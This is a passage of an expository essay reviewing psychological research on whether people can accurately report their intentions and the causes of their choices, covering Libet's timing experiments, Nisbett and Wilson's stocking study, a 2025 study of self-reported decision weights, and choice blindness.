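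Psychologists who preregister their studies have been no better at declaring changes to their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for preregistration. Only two had followed their plan exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

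## Can people report an intention while they are forming it or acting on it?

A trial registration is dated, so readers don't have to ask the researchers when they chose their primary outcome. An intention that Anna forms halfway to the window leaves no such record, so she has to notice it as it arises and put it into words then or a moment later. Psychologists have tested how well people can do this by asking them when they felt an urge to move a finger, and by having them talk while solving problems or making choices.

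### Timing the urge to move

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports the best-known experiment, which compared when people became aware of wanting to move with when the readiness potential began. The readiness potential is brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement, measured as a slow shift in voltage at the scalp. It can begin a second or more before the movement.

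Each student sat in a lounge chair with electrodes on the scalp and right forearm, looking at the centre of a small round screen. A spot of light moved round the edge like the second hand of a clock, but took 2.56 seconds per lap instead of 60. The student waited for one full lap, then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand when they felt like it. In most sessions, students were told to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to act. A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

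In other runs, students reported when they had actually moved, or when they had felt a faint pulse that the experimenters delivered to the hand at unpredictable times. The readiness potential is too weak to time from a single movement, so Libet and colleagues averaged recordings of 40 movements at a time. They had usable data from five students.

*What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews this experiment and the many that followed. It also summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and others of almost 40 similar studies. The table gives average times in milliseconds relative to the movement; negative times are before it.

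| Event | 1983 experiment | 2021 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | −535 (no planning recalled), −1,025 (some planning) | −698 |
| Reported wish to move | −204 | −122 |
| Reported movement | −86 | +13 |

When the students recalled no planning, the brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of having decided on it. The meta-analysis confirmed the order of events and put the gap at 479 milliseconds, but that figure came from only six published studies, and their results varied a lot.

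The experimenters could use the pulse on the hand to check the students' timing, since they knew when they had delivered it. On average, the students reported it 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error moves the wish to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which makes the gap slightly wider. The students also reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, an error that is harder to correct for and that Libet and colleagues had not expected.

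The students in Libet's experiment gave the time of their intention from memory after they had moved, so they were not reporting it as they formed it. Triggiani and colleagues distinguish four times: when the brain state begins, when the person becomes conscious of it, the time the person reports, and when the person makes the report. Libet put the first at 550 milliseconds before the movement, the second at 150, the third at 200, and the fourth at a few seconds after the movement. No instrument recorded when the students became conscious of the brain state. Libet calculated that time by subtracting their average error in timing a pulse to the hand from the times they reported, which assumes that people misjudge the time of a wish by as much as they misjudge the time of a pulse.

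### Predicting which button

Mistakes in reporting matter when the gap is only a few hundred milliseconds. The readiness potential also does not show which option someone will choose. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) addressed both problems with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they pressed either a left or a right button, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. In 88.6 per cent of trials, they reported deciding within a second before the movement.

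Pattern-recognition software found information about the coming choice in two brain regions, one at the very front and one towards the back, seven seconds before people reported deciding. Blood flow lags behind nerve cell activity, so that activity may have occurred up to ten seconds before the report.

The 2008 article describes the accuracy of these predictions as high. Soon (2017), in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, the dissertation that includes the study, gives it as about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each of the twelve participants in the analysis completed ten runs, and for every run the researchers estimated one pattern of activity for all the left presses and one for all the right presses. The software classified these patterns rather than single presses. At each point in time, it classified about 12 of each person's 20 patterns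 correctly, against the 10 expected from guessing.

A result of 12 out of 20 doesn't show that the brain had settled on a button ten seconds ahead, because activity that leaned slightly towards one button and could still change could produce the same result. A firm decision would also produce it if measured imprecisely, as it is with functional MRI. In a later study, Soon found much the same accuracy when people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, so the signal didn't only reflect preparation to move a hand. In a 2008 press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person could still reverse it.

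Electrodes inside the brain give better predictions over shorter periods. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Itzhak Fried and others of epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The researchers used the activity of a group of neurons in an area involved in preparing movements to predict an imminent decision to move. Their predictions were more than 80 per cent accurate half a second before the time the patients gave for the decision. Inaccurate scalp recordings therefore can't explain the whole gap, although the times the patients gave could still be wrong.

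### Working out when one decided

Events after a movement can change when people say they decided to make it, which suggests that they don't note the time of the decision directly. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, had people press a button that they couldn't feel click, and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later as a false sign of when the press had happened. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. With every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had begun to act. In a second experiment, people who watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds put the decision 44 milliseconds later than people who saw it without the delay.

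So people seem to infer when they decided partly from when they think they moved. The video experiment doesn't show how much they rely on this. The reported time of the decision shifted by only about a third of the 120-millisecond delay, but participants could also feel their hand moving, so the video may not have shifted their sense of when they moved by the full delay.

In a 2007 experiment described by Triggiani and colleagues, Hakwan Lau and others applied a magnetic pulse over a brain area that helps to prepare movements, either as people moved or 200 milliseconds afterwards. Compared with a sham pulse, these pulses led people to place their intention 9 and 16 milliseconds earlier, respectively. Pulses half a second after the movement had no such effect. The brain must therefore still be working out the time of the intention for at least a fraction of a second after the movement. But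 a shift of 16 milliseconds is tiny compared with a gap of 350 or 479 milliseconds, so this experiment gives no reason to think that the gap is an illusion.

Other results suggest that people don't rely only on the time of the movement. In 2015, Zachary Douglas and others passed a weak current through parts of the brain and shifted the reported time of the intention by 60 to 70 milliseconds without shifting the reported time of the movement. Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole found in 2007 that a tone following the movement had no effect on the reported time of an intention when people knew in advance that they would have to report it. When people learned only afterwards which event to report, they gave about the same time for the intention, the movement and the tone. Apparently, people can tell these events apart if they know which one to watch for, and otherwise remember little more than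 that something happened around that time.

People can also be wrong about whether they had already decided. Bear and Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, asked people to choose quickly from a set of options before one was highlighted at random. When the highlight appeared very soon after people thought they had chosen, they reported having chosen the highlighted option more often than chance would predict. Nobody can predict a random highlight, so in some trials it must have influenced a choice that people experienced as already made.

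Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass found something similar in 2009. Their participants mostly pressed a button in response to a signal, but sometimes the signal changed colour after a delay, and they could then decide whether to press. Afterwards they said whether they had been able to decide or the colour had changed too late. Some of the presses they called decisions were about as fast as those in ordinary trials, where there was nothing to decide. Triggiani and colleagues take this to mean that people sometimes claimed to have decided on a press they could no longer have stopped.

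The answer also depends on who is reporting and how the experimenter asks. In a 2016 study by Peter Lush and others, people who were hard to hypnotise placed their wish to move about 100 milliseconds before the movement, while easily hypnotised people placed it 20 milliseconds after. The second group may have become aware of their intentions later, or they may have been worse at timing them. Nobody has found a way to tell which, because the only evidence of when someone became aware is what they say.

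### Interrupting people before they move

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on memory by interrupting people. In a 2008 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett had people move whenever they thought of doing so and played tones at unpredictable moments. Anyone who heard a tone while intending to move had to cancel the movement. The researchers estimated from the timing of the tones and movements that people could recognise an intention and act on that knowledge from 1.42 seconds before the movement until about 130 milliseconds before it, when it was too late to stop.

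That is more than a second earlier than people usually report. Matsuhashi and Hallett suggest that for most of this period people can notice an intention only if they are prompted to look for it. If so, asking "are you about to move?" gets an earlier and perhaps better answer than asking afterwards "when did you decide?" The readiness potential began even earlier in this experiment, 2.17 seconds before the movement. The prompt may also affect the answer, since someone with only a vague inclination to move may decide, because she heard the tone, that she had been about to.

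In 2013, Logan Schneider and others used scalp recordings to predict people's movements just before they happened, and asked them at that moment what they were thinking. About 30 per cent of the time, people said they weren't thinking of moving. About 15 per cent of the predictions were false alarms. That leaves another 15 per cent in which, on the review's interpretation, the brain had formed an intention the person didn't know about. This interpretation assumes that brain activity that predicts a movement is already an intention, which critics of Libet's experiment dispute.

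### Decision or background noise?

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, one of the authors of the review, and his colleagues proposed that the start of the readiness potential doesn't mark a decision. They supposed that activity in the brain builds up and leaks away while random noise pushes it up and down, and that a movement begins when the activity reaches a threshold. In each small step of time *dt*, the activity *u* changes by

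du = (I − ku) dt + cξ√dt.

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The leak *k* pulls the activity back down, and the last term is random noise, with *c* setting its size. Without the noise, the activity *u* would rise to *I*/*k* and stay there. If *I* is 1 and *k* is 5, that level is 0.2. With the threshold at 0.3, the person moves only when the noise carries the activity over it.

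If a movement begins when fluctuating brain activity reaches a threshold, the average across trials shows a slow ramp even though no decision starts it. The researcher lines up 40 recordings at the moment of movement and averages them backwards in time. Because the activity has reached the threshold at the end of every recording, it must have been rising shortly before. On any single trial, though, it had wandered up and down for a while and might as easily have drifted away again. The average water level before every wave that came over a harbour wall would also rise smoothly, although at no point in the rise was it settled that the wave would clear the wall.

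Schurger's model reproduces both the spread of waiting times and the early part of the readiness potential, up to about 150 milliseconds before the movement. If it is right, people commit to moving only when brain activity crosses a threshold, and a report of having decided 120 or 200 milliseconds before moving isn't obviously late. In 2018, he added a slightly lower threshold, which signals a coming movement when crossed. Slowly rising activity takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the higher one, so people who waited longer before moving should report an intention further ahead of the movement, and they did.

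The model was built to explain when people move, not which button they press. A similar explanation may work for Soon's results, since a slight random bias towards the left could decide a choice between two equally good buttons. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues extended the model to the shape of the readiness potential in both arbitrary and deliberate choices. It makes sense to treat these separately, because a student with no reason to flex now instead of two seconds from now has only noise to determine the timing, whereas someone considering a job offer has reasons that should matter much more than noise.

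### Why a finger is a poor model of a goal

Philosophers call an intention to do something now proximal and an intention to do it later distal. The timing experiments mostly concern proximal intentions, but participants also had a distal intention, formed when they agreed to take part, to flex a wrist or press a button some time in the next few seconds. They could have reported the content of this intention accurately at any point in the session, because the experimenter had told them what to do, though they could have been wrong about the timing.

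Anna's colleague wants to know what she intended by getting up, and doesn't care whether she decided 200 milliseconds before or after her legs moved. Unlike Anna, nobody in these experiments had two goals that would lead to the same movement.

People also do many things on purpose without a separate conscious intention for each. Triggiani and colleagues give the example of signalling before a left turn. A man driving to the airport may not remember signalling or know when he decided to, but he knows that he is driving to the airport. That goal has guided his actions for an hour, and he can still say what it is even if he is wrong about when he formed it by half a second, or even ten.

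One experiment came slightly closer to this situation. In 2014, Mikkel Vinding and others asked people to form an intention to press a key and then wait for one lap of the clock, about two and a half seconds, before pressing it. On average, people said they had formed the intention 2,558 milliseconds before the press. They could have worked out this seemingly accurate answer by counting back one lap, because they knew how long they had to wait. Even in this experiment, a distinctive brain signal began 382 milliseconds before the time they gave for the intention.

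John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the two-button study, told *Wired* in an interview that researchers cannot reproduce choices such as picking a house or a job very well in a scanner (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The "free will" experiment*, 2010). The timing experiments are good evidence that people reconstruct the moment of a small decision, but very weak evidence about whether people can say what they are trying to achieve this afternoon.

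### Thinking aloud

Psychologists study what people are trying to do over minutes, rather than milliseconds, by having them talk as they work. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) summarises Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's 1980 model of when this should succeed. In the model, people can report a recent thought while it is still in short-term memory. Short-term memory holds very little, so new thoughts push out old ones, some of which go into long-term memory while the rest are lost. People who describe their thinking afterwards can therefore report only what they stored and can find again.

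Suppose Anna multiplies 17 by 6 aloud, saying "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two" as the numbers pass through her mind. If the experimenter asks why she split off the ten, she has to produce something new, because she did it without thinking about why, probably as she learned to at school. Ericsson and Simon's model therefore treats "say what you are thinking" and "explain what you are doing" as different tasks. People doing the first task voice what already has their attention, while those doing the second have to come up with an account, and doing so may change what they do next.

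The model also implies that a record of someone thinking aloud will leave out whatever has become automatic. Anna can't say how she got from "seven times six" to "forty-two", because the answer just came to her. If a goal is so familiar that she no longer thinks about it, she may never mention it, even though it guides everything she does. The transcript would then contain her intermediate steps but not their purpose. Such a transcript and a language model's chain of thought are produced differently, even if they look similar, so evidence about one does not transfer to the other.

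If details fade from memory, people should be more accurate when they report soon after a judgement. Peter White tested this in 1980, in an experiment that MacCoun describes. Participants read short descriptions of 32 invented people and rated how much they liked each one. They also estimated how much each piece of information had affected their ratings, and White compared these estimates with the effects he calculated from the ratings. Participants who gave estimates straight after each judgement were more accurate on three of the five traits than those who gave them a week later.

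MacCoun's own experiment also used 32 descriptions, but he had a third of his participants think aloud as they made their judgements. He told another third to pay close attention and gave the rest no special instructions. Some participants reported what had influenced them immediately after judging, and others a week later. Their reports were better than chance, but neither thinking aloud nor anything else he varied made a significant difference to accuracy.

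This is a single master's thesis, and its failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. It also didn't test whether the thoughts people spoke aloud were accurate, since MacCoun scored the reports they gave after the judgements. But the result does count against the idea that talking through a decision helps people know what influenced it. A woman who says "he's honest, I like that" while rating someone has named something she considered, but she may still be unable to tell how much his honesty affected her rating compared with his sense of humour.

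Putting thoughts into words may also interfere with them. Jonathan Schooler and others found in 1992 that people who tried to verbalise their solutions to insight problems, where the answer tends to arrive all at once, did worse than people who worked in silence. Describing a face in words also impaired people's memory of it. Neither finding contradicts Ericsson and Simon if the participants were trying to translate thoughts that weren't verbal. But both suggest that thinking aloud is least disruptive for tasks such as arithmetic, where much of the thinking is already verbal.

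### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for their reasons while they are deciding can change what they do far more than asking whether they intend to do it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break".

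Half of the women, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their degree and career plans. The experimenter threw the reasons away in front of the women who had written them, and everyone then rated the posters. As if it were an afterthought, the experimenter then offered each woman a poster to take home and left the room while the woman chose. Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons (95 per cent) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64 per cent).

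About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter telephoned to ask whether the women still had their poster, had put it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. Yet when they first rated the posters, they had liked the one they went on to choose at least as much as the other women liked theirs, so they seem to have changed their minds and then changed them back.

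Wilson and colleagues think this happened because some qualities are easier to put into words than others. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. On average, the women wrote about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), even though the women who gave no reasons didn't much like the humorous posters. The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons also correlated very closely with her later ratings (0.93 on average). This correlation could arise partly because women wrote reasons to fit what they already felt, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the women were randomly assigned and the two groups should have felt much the same to begin with.

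This makes it hard to say whether the reasons were accurate. Suppose one of the women wrote that the cat poster made her laugh, and took it home. That may well have been why she chose it, so her reason could be a correct account of the choice. But it would be wrong about what she would have wanted if nobody had asked for her reasons, and it was a poor guide to what she would want in a month. Wilson and colleagues report the same pattern from earlier studies, in which the attitudes people expressed after analysing their reasons were poor predictors of what they later did.

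The study was small, and Wilson and colleagues generalise from it cautiously. The effect on the ratings appeared mainly among women who had taken few art courses, perhaps because people who know a subject have reasons that agree with each other and with their feelings. Explaining an attitude should do little harm when the plausible reasons for it are few and mostly correct. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people probably like for the reasons they would give. In other experiments, people who concentrated on how they felt, without trying to explain why, didn't change their attitudes in this way. This fits Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing a thought and explaining it.

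If Anna's colleague had asked her before she stood up, the results could therefore have depended on how he asked. If he had asked what was on her mind, she might have said that she wanted to get up. If he had asked why, the stuffy room would have been the easiest reason to give, and mentioning it might have led her to open the window, sit down again and keep listening.

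## Do people know afterwards what made them choose?

Anna's colleague asked why she had opened the window after she had already opened it, which is when people usually ask. She can no longer change the choice to fit her answer, but she may not know what led her to make it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Psychologists and philosophers have disputed this ever since, and in a set of experiments published in 2025, people were much more accurate than most experts expected.

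### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. A study of four different nightgowns with 378 people also found a bias to the right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered both effects by accident while trying to vary how the garments smelled.

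In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide", an American brand. Across eight cues, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

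When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. For each word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by an estimate of the number actually influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported a real influence, while for others more than twice as many people reported one as had probably been influenced.

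As with the shoppers and the lamp, some of the students' explanations may still have been right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer after a cue would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the cause the experimenters varied.

### Where the answers come from

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for a cause work out what would plausibly have had that effect, using theories about behaviour that they mostly share with those around them. On this account, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has asked himself why people enjoy parties. He may then have checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. His answer will often be true, because the shared theory is often true.

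If people explain their choices by guessing at plausible causes, someone who wasn't there should give much the same explanation. In one test, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without it predicted much the same effect.

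Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a fuller test. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was going to meet the reader. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who hadn't seen the file said how such facts would affect their own ratings. The table gives the correlations.

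| Judgement | Readers' reports with actual effects | Readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups were wrong about the other judgements in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

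They did accept that people have private knowledge of their sensations, emotions and plans, and that a person may know whether he "was or was not pursuing a particular intention". But they denied that people have access to the process by which one mental state leads to another. So they could accept that Anna knew she was trying to end the conversation, while doubting that she knew what had made her want to.

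Johansson, Hall and colleagues study how people defend choices they never made. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, and noted that no research programme was continuing its work.

### Was position a reason?

The interviewers asked the passers-by which stockings were best and why, which sounds like a request to say what was good about them. Suppose a woman answered that her pair was sheerer. All four pairs were the same, so she was wrong about the stockings. But if the last pair she examined looked sheerer to her, she correctly reported the consideration she acted on, much as Othello would if he gave Desdemona's infidelity as his reason. She only failed to explain why the pair looked that way. If she noticed no difference and thought of sheerness when the interviewer asked,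 she was confabulating, and the study doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, makes the related objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, when only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, someone could be aware of comparing and choosing stockings without knowing that the layout had affected her. The article also objects to treating reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, as introspection, so a woman who works out why she must have chosen a pair may get it wrong without her introspection having failed.

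This is a fair objection to using the stockings as evidence about introspection, but it does less to defend the accuracy of the answers. If a customer gives a false explanation for choosing a product, it is no more useful to someone who wants to know why she chose it if it came from reasoning rather than introspection.

The claim that people can't observe a mental process has a further difficulty. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011) discusses a later book in which Nisbett and Lee Ross define such a process as the means by which one mental event influences another, and say that it can only be inferred. If nobody can observe any causal process, no experiment is needed to show that people can't observe their own. Kozuch and Nichols point out that people might still have access to the states involved in a decision and infer which of them caused it. An experiment can test how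 good those inferences are.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether position was the relevant cause. People may have examined the stockings one by one from left to right, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that shoppers may have held off choosing the garments they saw first. Suppose a woman compares each new pair with the best so far and switches unless the new one is worse. If the pairs are identical, she will always end up with the last one. If she had started from the right, she would have ended up with the left-most pair. If an interviewer asks whether she chose her pair because of where it lay, she can reasonably say no, but she would be wrong to say that she chose it for the knit.

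Nisbett and Wilson admit that embarrassment could also explain some of the denials, because position is a silly reason for calling one pair of stockings better than another. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue more generally that an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest how participants are expected to respond, undermines the 1977 data.

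Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, summarises Newell and Shanks as claiming more broadly that more reliable and valid measures of awareness reveal more awareness. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much there is.

### What a tie with observers means

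Adair and Spinner also argue that similar answers from participants and observers don't show that participants lack access to what influenced them. On intelligence, for example, the women may have known directly what the observers guessed.

The correlations for the other judgements are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares average reports with average effects across only five facts. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the three low correlations are compatible with fairly accurate reports.

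Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half of the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and each woman knows which. Their reports average out to zero, so an observer who thinks the coffee makes no difference would seem as accurate as the women, despite being wrong about every one of them. Because each woman read only one version of the file, Nisbett and Bellows couldn't measure how a fact had affected any particular woman.

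Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the women had access to their mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that nothing could refute, and recommended asking under what conditions people have such access.

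### A hundred choices each

A researcher needs to see a person choose many times to find out what drives that person's choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. After the last choice, they reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

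The researchers then used the choices to estimate each person's actual weights and method of choosing, as other researchers have done with language models. The possible methods included shortcuts. Suppose a home's size has a weight of 0.75 and its kitchen a weight of 0.2, with both scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the homes are otherwise equal, someone who uses full weighting, which means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results, prefers A by 0.72 to 0.46, while someone who counts both attributes equally prefers B by 1.2 to 1.1. Others look at a single attribute, or note only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods including full weighting.

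Only 40 per cent of participants used full weighting. Earlier studies assumed that everyone did, so they probably compared some accurate reports with the wrong model of the person's choices. In tests on simulated decision-makers, the fitting procedure identified the right shortcuts at least 80 per cent of the time and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

The first study showed everyone the same pairs of homes, and the second generated new pairs for each person. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

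| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The third row matters because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. People's accuracy also didn't come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

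People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. They named the correct method two to three times as often as random guessing would (one time in six), but more than half still got some part of it wrong.

Morris and colleagues also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and the senior faculty among them expected 0.32. Only three experts predicted 0.80, and none went higher. They were too pessimistic about how well people know their own weights. Their prediction for the method, that 36 per cent would get it right, was much more accurate.

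### Paying someone else to watch

Two more studies added 421 observers, bringing the total across the five studies to 1,144 participants. Each observer saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made between homes or films, and had to click on the option that person had picked each time. The observer then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method and, unlike the earlier participant, earned a bonus for accuracy.

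The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, at about 0.63 and 0.32. The people who had made the choices were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than the observers to name the correct method. In the film study, however, their advantage on one of the other measures of method accuracy was too small to be reliable.

This is a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, because the observers here had watched a hundred choices, while those in the earlier study had a brief description of the situation. By the 1977 standard, the participants were aware of what had influenced them.

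But Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people can sometimes explain their own choices better than observers can, even without access to the mental process behind them. Someone may know, for example, that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back. Similarly, a participant might know from years of renting that she hates small homes, and report giving size a heavy weight without having noticed how she made these particular choices.

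Morris and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have had more past choices to draw on. Observers also did no better when they resembled the participant in traits such as age and race. But neither finding rules out private knowledge unrelated to experience or background. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't proved that people were introspecting.

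They suggest a better test, which is to change how people choose in a way those people would be unlikely to guess. Subtle visual cues can alter the weight people give to an attribute. If people could report the change, ordinary self-knowledge would not explain their accuracy well.

### When people get it right

The stocking study and the experiments with homes conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The people choosing homes saw the possible influences labelled a hundred times, and the questionnaire then listed the same nine attributes. They only had to say how much each attribute mattered, without having to identify the influences themselves. Position wasn't among the attributes, and the researchers shuffled which home appeared on which side. To check that people were taking the task seriously, they also excluded anyone who chose the same side on more than 80 per cent of trials, so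 the results wouldn't have included anyone with that strong a bias towards the right.

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report a cause accurately when it was in their mind at the time they were asked, it was a plausible cause, and there were few other plausible causes that had no effect. They expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to report fairly well how much weight they gave each factor, because their training had taught them what to look for. They expected accuracy to fall over time as people forgot what had been present. An attribute in a table meets the first two conditions about as well as anything could.

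Paying attention while choosing may also help people know what made them choose. Nisbett and Wilson said that their studies couldn't show what would happen if researchers told people to watch their own thinking. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Every participant got this instruction, so there was no comparison group to show how much difference it made.

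Even under these favourable conditions, individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread is noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. Differences in choice method, model fit and how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the spread. People who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no more accurate, so how insightful a person thinks she is doesn't help others decide whether to believe her. Kozuch and Nichols found in surveys that people overestimate their ability to introspect, especially on their decisions, though they don't think they can introspect on everything in their minds.

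Most everyday choices aren't presented as a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of less explicit influences. They also warn that people may not want to know, or to admit, what affected a choice about another person. Anna made such a choice. If she got up only to end the conversation, the stuffy room is the kind of competing explanation that Nisbett and Wilson expected to mislead people.

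## Why do people explain choices they did not make?

Morris and colleagues needed a hundred choices from each person to work out what usually drove that person's decisions. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect a false explanation of a single choice by secretly swapping the outcome, as in the earlier example of the two flats.

### A card trick with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, one face on each, and the participant pointed to one after looking for two seconds, five seconds or as long as he liked, depending on his group. On some trials, a second card showing the other face was hidden behind each card. The experimenter then laid the cards face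 down and slid the one hidden behind the participant's choice across the table, covering the chosen card with a sleeve. About two seconds after the faces had disappeared, the participant picked up a photograph of the face he had rejected and explained why he had chosen it.

Each person saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three. Leaving out two people who saw through the trick, there were 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of these (13 per cent) at once. The figure rises to 26 per cent if it includes people who later said they had noticed and could pick out the right picture, even if they also picked some wrong ones. People were no better at catching swaps when the two faces looked quite different than when they looked alike. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a swap if someone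 had tried it on them.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. People started to question their own motives in only 5 per cent of explanations after a swap.

Only some of these explanations were clearly false, because they named something that only the swapped face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said he had done so for her dark hair. Another participant, shown a solemn woman after the swap, said she had been chosen because she smiled, which was true only of the woman originally chosen. That participant gave the original reason without noticing that it no longer fitted. Many features belong to both faces, though. If Anna picks one face for its nice eyes and then says that the swapped one has nice eyes, she may be giving her real reason while looking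 at the wrong picture. Johansson and colleagues classify general remarks of this kind as confabulation, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are.

### Jam, tea and the wording of reasons

People may just be bad at telling strangers' faces apart, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) used taste and smell instead in *Magic at the marketplace*. At a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, 180 shoppers compared two jams and smelled two teas. Each trick jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam in each half. After a shopper had tasted from a jar, one experimenter screwed the lid back on and quietly turned the jar over while another asked questions. The shopper named a favourite and took another spoonful to explain the choice, but that spoonful was the other jam.

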